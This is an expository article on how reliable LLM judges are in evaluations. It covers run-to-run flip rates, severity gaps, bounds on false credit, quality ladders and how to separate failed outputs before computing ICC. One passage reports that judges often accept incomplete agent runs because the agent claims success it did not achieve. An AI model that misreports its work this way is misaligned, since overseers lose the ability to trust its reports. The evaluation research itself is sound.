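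Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested whether this noise disappears when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, is set to zero. Four judges each made 5,000 comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark ten times. They also scored single answers from MT-Bench from 1 to 10. The flip rate here is the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If one run in ten differs from the other nine, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 20 percent. The previous study would have counted 10 percent.

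| Judge | Flip rate on Arena-Hard | How often the lead between two models changed on MT-Bench | Average MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.74% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 14.71% | 7.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.39% | 9.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 12.15% | 8.33 |

The Arena-Hard rates differ about fortyfold. Ayyagari did not prevent the cloud service from reusing stored replies, so the true rates may be higher and Claude Haiku's stability may be partly due to reuse. The MT-Bench columns are again evidence against explaining stability simply by how close scores are to the ends of the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave similar average scores, but the lead changed about 20 times as often with Sonnet. Gemini scored closest to the maximum but was not the most stable.

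As with the 29 questions, a minority of cases caused the instability. Gemini's verdict never changed in 87.5 percent of the Arena-Hard comparisons. In the rest, about 40 percent of pairs of runs disagreed. If a judge returns yes with probability p, two runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50 percent when p is 0.5 and about 2 percent when p is 0.01. Clear cases are therefore very stable. For example, a judge will almost never return yes when checking an empty file against a criterion such as "gives a source for every figure", so its verdict will rarely change.

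Such verdicts also reveal little about quality. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, use a formula for this when choosing which rubric criteria are worth a judge's time:

information = a² × φ² / [P(1 − P)]

P is the chance that a response of a given quality meets the criterion, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the point corresponding to P, and a is how sharply the criterion separates good responses from poor ones. For the same a, a criterion with a 50 percent chance of being met provides about nine times as much information as one with a 1 percent chance, so the verdicts a judge repeats most consistently are the least useful for telling outputs apart.

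Other repeated-run studies found more noise. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each and calculated alpha between the runs. On SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. On MT-Bench comparisons, alpha was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, and even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3 percent of the time. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts, with ten ratings of each response. At least 20 percent of ratings differed from the judge's most frequent score, although the scores were bunched near the top of the scale.

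Haldar and Hockenmaier also found that a judge's repeated scores agreed much less for the fluency of summaries than for their coherence or consistency. Range restriction may be part of the reason. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the experts' median fluency rating was 5, the maximum, for 86 percent of 1,600 summaries.

Evaluators can make a judge more repeatable without making it more accurate. In the study of 29 questions, setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o-mini's average flip rate from 13.3 to 2.8 percent and GPT-4.1-mini's from 13.9 to 7.9 percent. But when Haldar and Hockenmaier turned off random sampling on SummaC, all three judges were slightly less accurate than in an average single run with sampling. Qwen3's accuracy fell from 79.4 to 79.2 percent, while a majority vote over three sampled runs reached 80.6 percent.

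### Judges that repeat themselves but disagree with each other

When an output has failed, a judge's scores tend to agree across repeated runs and with other judges' scores. On other outputs, one kind of agreement can occur without the other.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports judges' scores for answers that were often weak but had not necessarily failed. A 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, tiny by current standards, wrote 300 answers to questions on mathematics, reasoning, writing and other subjects. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each scored every answer three times from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3 percent of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3 percent. Yet the two judges' scores for the same answer differed by 16.86 points on average.

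Most of that gap arose because Llama gave higher scores. On average, it scored the answers 23 points higher than nine human raters did, while Qwen scored them 9.5 points higher. The judges also ordered the answers differently. Their scores had a correlation of 0.53 with each other and of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the humans' scores. The humans' scores had a correlation of 0.97 with one another, so noise in their ratings cannot explain the judges' low correlations with them. For mathematics answers, Llama's correlation with the humans was 0.03, so its very stable scores contained almost no information about which answers people preferred.

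Running a judge many times does not remove this kind of disagreement. In the study of 29 questions, the two judges' majority verdicts matched on only 22, even though each majority came from 50 trials. The remaining disagreement therefore came mostly from differences in the judges' preferences. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe a similar pattern in their safety evaluation, where individual judges were reasonably consistent across languages but disagreed substantially with one another.

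Some of the disagreement comes from the rubric. Huang and colleagues rewrote theirs so that judges could count specific features of a conversation. The spread between strong judges fell by 85 percent, and their scores matched exactly in 19 of 20 cases. The scores of a weaker judge, Qwen2.5 7B, barely changed. Giving an empty file a zero is similar to scoring with the countable rubric, because both depend on easily checked facts.

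### Differences in severity

Severity is a judge's tendency to score everything lower than other judges do. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured it on 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Twelve judges each scored every essay three times. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them, a difference of 219 points.

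The judges' correlations with the human marks did not reveal this, because correlations ignore constant gaps. All twelve fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Similar correlations with the human marks also do not prove that the judges ranked the essays alike. If two judges each correlate 0.5 with the human marks, the correlation between them could in principle be anything from −0.5 to 1. Sunkavalli's breakdown of the variance in scores is better evidence on that question.

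| Source of variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays, including their topics | 60.2% |
| Differences in judges' overall severity | 16.7% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Run-to-run noise | 7.8% |
| Judges differing in severity by topic | 1.0% |

When differences in severity are left out, the reliability of a single score for ranking the essays is 60.2 / 83.3, or 0.72. Two judges' scores should correlate at roughly the same level, so the judges ranked the essays in broadly similar order. A fixed pass mark requires counting severity as error, which lowers reliability to 0.60. Both figures depend on the sample, which Sunkavalli chose to cover the full range of human marks. Extra runs could remove only the 7.8 percent of the variance.

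With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite, a cheap and severe judge, wrongly failed 56 percent of all the essays, taking the human marks as correct. After Sunkavalli corrected the judge's average using 100 essays with human marks, that share fell to 10 percent, but another 16 percent of the essays then wrongly passed. The correction removed the constant gap between the judge's scores and the human marks, but not the disagreement about individual essays.

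Trained human raters differ far less in severity than LLM judges do. In four sets of English school essays, the average marks of two trained raters differed by 1 percent of the scale or less, while the gap between the most generous and most severe LLM judges was 15 to 33 percent. Comparing the extremes of eleven judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the difference. But when Sunkavalli compared standard deviations, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters.

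If the most generous and the most severe judge both recognise that an essay is blank, both give it 0 and the 219-point gap between them disappears. An evaluator can't assume that a gap measured at one point on the scale holds elsewhere. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth and 216 points below for the strongest fifth. Chance errors in the human marks inflate this pattern, since some essays are in the bottom fifth only because a person marked them too low. Sunkavalli therefore repeated the analysis on the English essays, using one human rater to sort them and the other as the reference. The judges still compressed their scores towards the middle in two of the four sets, but the effect was absent in one set and reversed in the other.

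A judge's severity also affects how often it gives completed outputs the lowest score. In the study of emotional attachment to chatbots, one judge gave 0 to about half the replies, and the other gave 0 to fewer than a tenth. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, when the two judges disagreed with the experts on fluency, they usually scored it lower. Gemma 3 matched the experts' median on only 13 percent of summaries, whereas always answering 5 would have matched it on 86 percent. Both judges' unrounded scores still had a modest positive rank correlation with the experts' ratings.

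### Failed outputs in these studies

None of these studies compares the same judges on failed and completed outputs. Most measure in some detail either how repeatable a judge's scores are or how much judges differ, but on outputs chosen for other reasons.

| Study | Runs per judge | Comparison between judges | Outputs scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* | 50 | Two judges | Strong answers only |
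| Ayyagari | 10 | Four judges | Answers from ten models, some of them cut off |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | 3 | Each judge with humans | Summaries and chatbot conversations |
| Tiwari | 3 | Two judges, and each with humans | Short answers from a very small model |
| Sunkavalli | 3 | Twelve judges, and each with human marks | Essays of at least 50 words |
| Huang and colleagues | 2, for one judge | Five judges | Emotional-support conversations |
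| He and colleagues | Repeatability not measured | Each judge with humans | Code summaries, commit messages and code |

Sunkavalli excluded essays under 50 words, which removed those most like an empty file. Tiwari kept answers as short as three characters, some of which may have been unusable, but did not report results for them separately.

Ayyagari's data come closest to a test of partial failures. A length limit cut off about 13 percent of the answers on the Arena-Hard benchmark but barely affected those on another, AlpacaEval 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the ten models almost identically on AlpacaEval 2, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but the correlation was 0.64 on Arena-Hard. Ayyagari suggests that judges may differ in how they treat an incomplete answer, in which case partial failures would have increased disagreement rather than produced shared low marks. The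 benchmarks also use different questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the incomplete answers caused the lower correlation. Ayyagari proposes generating the affected answers again with a higher limit and having the judges compare them again.

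## What does a unanimous zero show about the judges, and what further test is needed?

When three judges all give the empty market report 0, none of them has credited work that isn't there. This is informative because judges can make that mistake, and *OmniStepBench* reported unsupported scores for failed runs. An evaluator can measure how often this happens, but needs a different test of how judges score work that is present but poor.

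### Preferences between blank texts

A light sensor produces a small current even in complete darkness, which engineers call dark current. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* uses the term for a judge's tendency to prefer one of two texts when it has no reason to. The judge compares two texts and can choose the first, the second or a tie. The texts are either both empty, both made up only of spaces, or identical copies of an ordinary text, so the right verdict is always a tie. Dark current is the share of verdicts in which the judge picks a winner instead.

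Llama-3.1-8B named a winner in 80 of 120 verdicts, a dark current of 0.667. Qwen2.5-14B never named one in its 120 verdicts, and the larger Qwen2.5-32B also had a dark current of 0.

Llama's figure combines blank pairs with identical non-empty pairs, and the paper does not report separate results, so the figure is not a rate for blank texts. If two-thirds of the 120 pairs were non-empty, Llama could have declared a tie on every blank pair and still scored 0.667.

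The experiment shows that a judge can report a difference where none exists, but not how often judges would score an empty market report above 0. Two identical texts differ only in their position in the prompt, and Llama has a strong habit of choosing by position. When it compared 60 pairs of equally good texts in both orders, it chose the same position both times in 58 of them. A judge that scores one file at a time has no positions to choose between.

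Qwen2.5-14B's results show more clearly why a clean record on empty texts is not enough to call a judge reliable. The model showed no false preferences between empty or identical texts. But when it compared 60 pairs of texts that met the same requirements in different words, judging each pair in both orders, it named a winner in 119 of 120 verdicts. In 27 pairs it chose the same text both times, which could reflect a real preference for one wording. In 32 pairs it chose the same position both times, so its verdict depended on the order of the texts.

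### How much evidence a run of zeros provides

Suppose a panel gives credit to a share q of failed outputs, where credit means a mark above 0 from at least one judge. The chance that n independent failed outputs all get unanimous zeros is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on q is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

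| Independent failed outputs, all given 0 | Upper bound on the false-credit rate | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | too rough to use |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

A unanimous zero on one empty market report is therefore compatible with almost any rate of false credit. Even a panel that gave no false credit on thirty failed outputs could wrongly reward nearly one failure in ten.

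The same rule can bound how often a system catches problems. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 test conversations, and the automated quality gate caught none of them. The rule gives 3/23, so the gate's true detection rate for such defects could be as high as 13 percent.

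This calculation requires independent failed outputs. If a judge scores one empty file 30 times and gives it 0 each time, the evaluator has 30 zeros but only one failed output. The judge might always give 0 to an empty file and 2 to a file containing an error message, and 30 runs on the empty file would not reveal the 2s.

Repeated runs can be exact copies of one another. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of judges for a dental hygiene coach, the researchers set the judges' temperature to 0. Some judges' replies lacked scores, and when the researchers reran the judges they hosted themselves, the same scores were missing.

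Even when the runs vary, they may add little. If votes on the same output have a correlation of ρ, n votes contain about as much information as this many independent ones:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation ρ for juries made up of repeated votes from one model. On LLMBar, a benchmark of paired answers, ρ ranged from 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and from 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. At those values, thirty votes would be worth about 1.0 to 1.1 independent votes for Qwen3 and 1.4 to 1.5 for MiniMax. These correlations come from ordinary answers and could easily be higher on an empty file.

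Adding judges does not increase n either, since three judges who read the same ten files have still seen only ten failures. The bound also covers only the kinds of failure in the sample. Thirty blank files from 30 different tasks are better than one file scored 30 times, but they provide no bound for crashed runs that leave a long log or a confident closing message.

### Poor work that looks complete

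A judge can recognise an empty file without checking any claims, but to reject finished work that is faulty, it has to find the fault. Several studies have found that judges are much worse at rejecting faulty work than at accepting good work.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts had labelled each piece of feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid. Invalid feedback suggested something incorrect or referred to code that did not exist. Most judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback.

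Overall accuracy does not reveal this because only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96 percent of valid items and catches 25 percent of invalid ones is right about 91 percent of the time, while a judge that accepted every item would be right 92.5 percent of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5 percent, but it accepted only 83.8 percent of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge. A majority vote of all 14 judges caught 19.2 percent of the invalid feedback, so the judges often agreed on accepting a mistake. When Jain and colleagues instead rejected any feedback that at least four judges labeled invalid, the share caught rose to 30.9 percent.

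Judges have similar trouble with low-quality summaries. *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges could find poor news summaries. Experts had rated the summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the paper counted a rating of 1 to 3 as poor. These are GPT-4's results.

| Quality | Summaries that experts rated poor | Share of those that GPT-4 found | Share of GPT-4's "poor" verdicts that experts shared |
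|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 40.9% | 48% | 79% |
| Consistency with the source | 9.6% | 71% | 65% |
| Fluency | 7.1% | 43% | 52% |
| Relevance | 21.1% | 69% | 44% |

GPT-4 missed more than half of the incoherent summaries. A developer who relied on it to find bad outputs would still have had to read the summaries it had not flagged. The cut-off at 3 includes middling work, so GPT-4 may have missed some summaries by only a single point. A panel of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B found poor summaries slightly better than the best single model did.

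GPT-4 and most of the judges of Python feedback are old, but newer models also miss failures. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 recordings of agents operating computers and phones. Three people labelled each run as a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge, caught 88.9 percent of the failed runs. On a harder subset of 284 runs, it caught 69.7 percent of the failures, GPT-4o caught 17.2 percent and Qwen3-VL-30B caught 1.5 percent. Most of the subset came from runs on which the human labellers had disagreed, so lower figures were expected, but three of the 27 judges caught fewer than a tenth of its failures.

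Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an incomplete task as a success, which accounted for two-thirds of all errors. Sun and colleagues attribute this mistake to the judges' reliance on the agent's account of what it did. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions from the recording changed 22.7 percent of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge saw changed only 5 to 7 percent. A failed agent that announces success is therefore likely to fool a judge. An empty file contains no claim of success, so a test on empty files leaves out the main cause of the errors.

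The coffee brand's ordering agent is an extreme case. In an earlier set of 381 test conversations, its quality gate reported 121 failures, and in every one the agent had returned no response. In another 144 conversations, the agent responded and the LLM judge noted a possible quality problem, but the gate passed them all. Zhang and colleagues, who built the system, found that the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, and never used the judge's scores. The fault was in the software, since the judge had often noticed the problem. But anyone who had tested the gate only on missing responses would have thought it worked well.

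### Agreement that a run failed, disagreement about why

Judges who all give a failed run 0 may disagree completely about what went wrong. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, collected 47 runs in which a coding agent had failed its task, as determined by software tests rather than a judge's opinion. Four OpenAI models read each run and marked the step where the agent first made a mistake, or answered that there was none. They also read ten successful runs, without access to the test results that would have distinguished these from the failures.

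| Judge | Answered "no mistake" on the 47 failed runs | Marked a mistake in the 10 successful runs | Same answer in all three passes over 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 8 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 8 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| OpenAI o3 | 13 | 3 | 5 |

If the four judges had seen the test results when they scored these runs, they could have given 47 unanimous zeros. Those zeros would have hidden how often the judges disagreed about the cause. Across all 57 runs, including the successful ones, GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer about the cause on 21, and GPT-6.1 Sol matched both of them on only 3. Some of this disagreement is noise, because GPT-5.5 and o3 often changed their own answers when they judged the same run again. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra changed theirs less often and agreed with each other on 52 of the 57 runs.

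That close match did not make the two GPT-6 models right. To find where each run went wrong, Shen and colleagues restarted the agent from many points in the run, an average of 331 restarts per run, and counted how often it succeeded. The four judges marked 162 steps in the failed runs. The agent's chance of success did not fall at 107 of those steps, and only 7 were at the point where it fell most. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each marked 3 of those 7.

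A judge could correctly identify an early mistake from which the agent was still likely to recover, so a marked step with no fall in the chance of success isn't necessarily a wrong answer. But a developer deciding where to intervene needs the step where the agent lost its chance. Restarting runs at the best point according to the measurements raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting them at the steps the judges marked lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08.

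### Why a judge must also respond to differences

If a panel of judges gives every empty report a 0, a program that prints 0 for every file would match their scores exactly. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures that would expose such a program. Invariance is how often a judge keeps its verdict after an edit that should make no difference, such as a change of wording. Sensitivity is how often it changes its verdict after an edit that changes the correct answer. A judge that always returns the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.

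Seven judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. For a fair comparison, each judge's cut-off was set so that invariance was at least 0.90. Invariance then averaged 0.945 and sensitivity averaged 0.319, so judges that rarely reacted to harmless edits also missed about two-thirds of the edits that mattered. Unanimous zeros on empty files do not measure sensitivity.

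### A ladder from empty to complete

An evaluator can measure sensitivity with a quality ladder, a series of outputs that each meet one more requirement than the last. The evaluator knows the correct order in advance from how the outputs were made. For the market report, the test could run as follows.

1. List five requirements, for example the size of the market, its growth rate, the main competitors, their prices and a recommendation.
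2. Write a full-length report that meets none of them, then one that meets the first, one that meets the first two, and so on up to all five. Keep the lengths similar, so that a judge cannot get the order right by preferring longer reports.
3. Add an empty file below the lowest report. It cannot match the others in length, so it needs its own place in the results.
4. Write a second version of each report that meets the same requirements in different words. The two versions should get about the same score.
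5. Have every judge score every output several times in separate calls and in random order, using the prompt and scale of the real evaluation.
6. Repeat the whole procedure for other tasks, because ten tasks provide far more independent evidence than ten runs on one.

These invented scores show what the results might look like for three judges that all pass the test on the empty file.

| Output | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
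|---|---|---|---|
| Empty file | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full-length report, no requirements met | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| One requirement met | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Two met | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Three met | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Four met | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| All five met | 9 | 10 | 6 |

Judge B gives each report a different score from the next. Judge A scores severely and gives 0 to reports that meet two or fewer requirements, so its scores hide differences among those reports that a developer might need to see. Judge C's scores depend on whether a report exists and on almost nothing else.

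The evaluator should calculate agreement on individual outputs, separately for each step of the ladder, because averages can make agreement look much better. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), three judges scored the work of 32 language models. Their rankings of the models correlated at 0.99, but their scores for individual outputs correlated at only 0.72.

### What a ladder found

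*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* includes a ladder of this kind, with five requirements for each of ten tasks. The judges compared pairs of texts instead of scoring them one at a time. The table gives the results next to those from the empty, blank and identical pairs.

| Judge | Named a winner between empty, blank or identical texts | Named a winner between equally good texts | Chose the better text, one requirement apart | Chose the better text, five requirements apart |
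|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.7% | 100% | 61% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 25.8% | 94% | 100% |

All three judges were right every time when the texts differed by five requirements, although this test had only 20 comparisons per judge. An evaluator who compared only the worst texts with the best would have found no difference between Llama and the Qwen models. When the texts differed by one requirement, Llama did little better than chance, and its accuracy reached 75 percent only when they differed by four.

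The two Qwen models would be just as hard to tell apart using blank texts. The 14B model names a winner almost regardless of whether there is one, and only the equally good texts showed this. Which model is the better judge depends on the purpose, since the 14B model caught every one-step difference and the 32B model missed 6 percent.

The researchers then gave Qwen2.5-32B a stricter prompt, which told it to declare a tie whenever two texts differed only in wording, style, fluency or length. The model stopped naming winners between equally good texts, but its detection of one-step differences fell from 94 to 50 percent. Whenever it missed a difference, it declared a tie rather than choosing the worse text. It still detected every difference of five requirements.

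A rubric that tells judges to be strict could likewise lead them to give zero to weak outputs that differ in quality. An evaluator could detect this by having judges score a ladder of outputs of increasing quality, but not by having them score empty files. The experiment tested the stricter prompt on one model, and *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* does not report dark current under that prompt.

A ladder also tests only the kind of difference built into it. In the study of scientific claims, all seven judges were better at noticing when a claim had been changed to cover more situations than when it had been changed to express more certainty, by an average of 0.121 in sensitivity. A judge that counts requirements well may still miss a false figure in a report that meets all five. To test for faults like that, the evaluator needs real outputs that people have marked.

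### Consensus and agreement with people

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, gave their judges a simpler test before the main experiment. They wrote five clearly good and five clearly bad items for each of three benchmarks. To pass, a judge had to return readable scores, never score the bad item in a pair above the good one, and give at most one pair equal scores. This is a stronger test than a set of empty files, because a judge that gives everything 0 would fail it.

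It caught real problems. GPT-6 Luna failed with reasoning turned off and passed after the researchers raised the reasoning setting by one step. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed because its replies were in the wrong format. The researchers later traced this to the service that delivered the replies, but by then they had already replaced the model with a newer version.

Two judges can agree and both be wrong. A criterion for medical conversations required that the response ask no follow-up questions, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a response that consisted only of follow-up questions. Claude Haiku correctly wrote in its explanation that the response broke the rule, but then recorded the criterion as met. Han and Kim added the allowance for one tied pair after this result and checked that it would not have let any other failed judge pass.

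All five judges in the final panel passed, but they agreed only moderately on the real material. With the original rubrics, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.659 for chatbot dialogues, 0.577 for news summaries and 0.375 for medical conversations.

The main experiment tested whether clearer rubrics would help. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the criteria on which the judges disagreed most, without using any human ratings. On the news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another, measured by alpha, rose by 0.069 (95 percent interval 0.046 to 0.092). Rewriting an equal number of other criteria produced almost none of this gain. But the judges' agreement with human experts, measured by rank correlation, changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021).

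On the other two benchmarks, alpha changed by less than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest meaningful effect. Consensus therefore rose meaningfully on only one dataset, and the interval for agreement with the experts includes both a small gain and a small loss. Still, an evaluator who measured success by agreement among judges would have preferred the rewritten rubric without any evidence that its scores were closer to the experts'.

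A likely reason is that rewriting an ambiguous criterion can give it a meaning the experts did not intend. If "relevant" could mean "on the topic" or "important to the reader", the judges will agree more once the rubric specifies one, even if the experts meant the other. Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreements to find unclear criteria, and a small set of human ratings or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

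## How should evaluators separate failed outputs from the rest?

Evaluators should identify failed outputs before any judge scores them, using a rule that does not depend on the judges' scores. They should then exclude the failures from the reliability calculation but keep them in the system's performance score. Suppose a company gives its market-report agent 100 tasks and 40 fail. The company needs the failure rate to decide whether the agent is usable, but the scores on those 40 failures do not show how well its judges grade the other 60 reports.

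### Define failure before scoring

The rule should rely on facts that software or a person can check without assessing quality. For each output, the evaluator records one status.

| Status | How the evaluator can tell | Market reports |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | The file is missing or contains no text | 17 |
| Crashed | The agent's log ends with an error | 11 |
| Truncated | The text stops because the agent reached its length limit | 8 |
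| Refused | The text declines a task that the agent should have done | 4 |
| Completed | None of the above | 60 |

A crash often leaves an empty file, so the rule has to state whether to label that output as crashed or empty. Separating truncation from crashes matters to developers because a higher length limit may fix truncation but will not stop a crash. A finished report that is wrong throughout still counts as completed, even if every judge gives it 0.

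The evaluator should write the rule before seeing any scores, to avoid defining failures by the zeros themselves.

Software can detect most empty, crashed and truncated files, but someone usually has to read a refusal to recognise it. If the evaluator asks the judges to decide whether an output failed, they should answer that as a separate yes-or-no question before they give a mark. Suppose two judges both call 38 outputs failed, both call 57 completed and disagree about 5. They agree on 95 percent, and Cohen's kappa is about 0.90, which is good evidence that they can recognise a failed output. The evaluator should report this separately from their agreement on quality. A person should then settle the five disputed cases, because dropping them would remove the hardest ones.

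When software makes the decision, there is no agreement between judges to report.

### Record unreadable judge replies separately

When a judge's reply can't be parsed, the evaluator should leave the score blank and record the reason in a separate column, because the parse failure is not evidence about the market report.

How evaluators treat these blanks can greatly change a judge's apparent accuracy. When Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 210 science answers, 30 of its replies were unreadable. Zhu calculated how often the model's marks put an answer on the correct side of a pass mark, treating the 30 unreadable replies in three different ways. The last column is derived from Zhu's figures.

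| Pass mark (out of 10) | Accuracy, unreadable replies left out | Accuracy, unreadable replies reject the answer | Accuracy, unreadable replies count as errors | Answers among the 30 that deserved rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.862 | 0.824 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.852 | 0.795 | 12 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.852 | 0.771 | 17 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.881 | 0.786 | 20 |

At a pass mark of 5, the judge's accuracy is therefore 0.928, 0.852 or 0.795. The middle figure comes from rejecting all 30 answers for which the judge's reply was unreadable, which is correct for the 12 that deserved to fail. At a pass mark of 7, the same rule would be correct for 20 of them, and the evaluation would appear to have judged those 20 correctly even though it had no readable verdict on any of them.

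A company whose software rejects an answer when it cannot read the judge's reply should expect 0.852 from the whole process. The 0.795 figure is a worst case. The 0.928 figure describes the judge's marking when its reply is readable, but it may not hold for all 15 questions, because the unreadable replies came from only three of them, and two of those three lost all 14 of their answers. Zhu did not establish whether truncation, formatting or refusals caused the unreadable replies.

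*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* includes an audit of this kind. Five judges scored 1,200 responses from six versions of a dental hygiene coach on seven qualities, such as correctness and relevance, so each judge should have returned 8,400 scores. All but one of the qualities had five permitted levels from 0 to 1.

| Judge | Missing scores | Scores off the permitted levels | Constant cells (out of 42) |
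|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 137 | 123 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54 | 671 | 0 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 7 | 181 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A cell is one judge's scores for one quality and one version of the coach, and it is constant if all the scores are the same. All seven constant cells contained only the top mark. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, gave every response full marks for following instructions in four of the six versions. The researchers kept all seven cells but flagged them. An evaluator can use the same check to find columns of zeros.

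The researchers compared the judges only on responses that all five had scored for the quality in question, rather than filling in missing scores. This left between 378 and 400 of the 400 responses in the main comparison. They acknowledge that the results describe only the responses that every judge scored, since Gemma's missing scores were more common with longer prompts.

Replacing missing scores with zeros would have been worse. Gemma failed to return 57 of its 1,200 correctness scores, and the rest averaged roughly 0.93. Entering 57 zeros would have lowered its average by about 0.04, which is more than the largest difference in correctness that any judge found between the two fully trained coaches (0.036).

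Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgments and found that some judges had returned empty replies because the length limit left room for a score but not for the preceding reasoning. Another fault left no visible gap and made the judges look perfectly stable. The service that passed requests to the models was storing their replies, and at first 99.8 percent of repeated requests returned an exact copy of an earlier reply. Anand detected this because the log included an identifier for every response. The log also recorded the model version, the time and a fingerprint of the prompt, and other evaluators could record all of these with little effort.

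### Calculate reliability and performance on different sets

Suppose two judges score all 100 market report files from 0 to 10. On the 60 completed reports, the average of the two marks is 4 for 15 reports, 6 for 30 and 8 for the other 15. The judges give the same mark to 27 reports, differ by two points on 24 and differ by four points on 9. Both judges give 0 to 37 of the 40 failures. The other three are truncated reports, which Judge A scores 0 and Judge B scores 2.

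In the ICC formula for two judges, "between" is twice the variance of the reports' average marks, and "within" is half the squared difference between the judges, averaged over the reports. For the completed reports:

between = 2 × 120 / 59 = 4.07

within = (24 × 2 + 9 × 8) / 60 = 2.00

ICC = (4.07 − 2.00) / (4.07 + 2.00) = 0.34

The same calculation for all 100 files gives (19.50 − 1.26) / (19.50 + 1.26), or 0.88.

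| | Completed | Failed | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of outputs | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Both judges gave 0 | 0 | 37 | 37 |
| Both judges gave the same mark | 45% | 92.5% | 64% |
| Average gap between the judges (points) | 1.4 | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Standard deviation of the marks | 1.7 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| ICC | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.88 |
| System's average score, with failures counted as 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 3.6 |

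The reliability figure to report for grading finished work is 0.34. The pooled 0.88 should appear beside it, along with the counts, the spread of the marks and the number of unanimous zeros, so that readers can see why the two figures differ. Zhu similarly recommends reporting any reliability value with the number of outputs, the number of separate questions and the standard deviation of the correct scores.

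The ICC of −0.03 for the failed outputs is another case of the kappa paradox, because the judges disagreed on the only three that received any credit.

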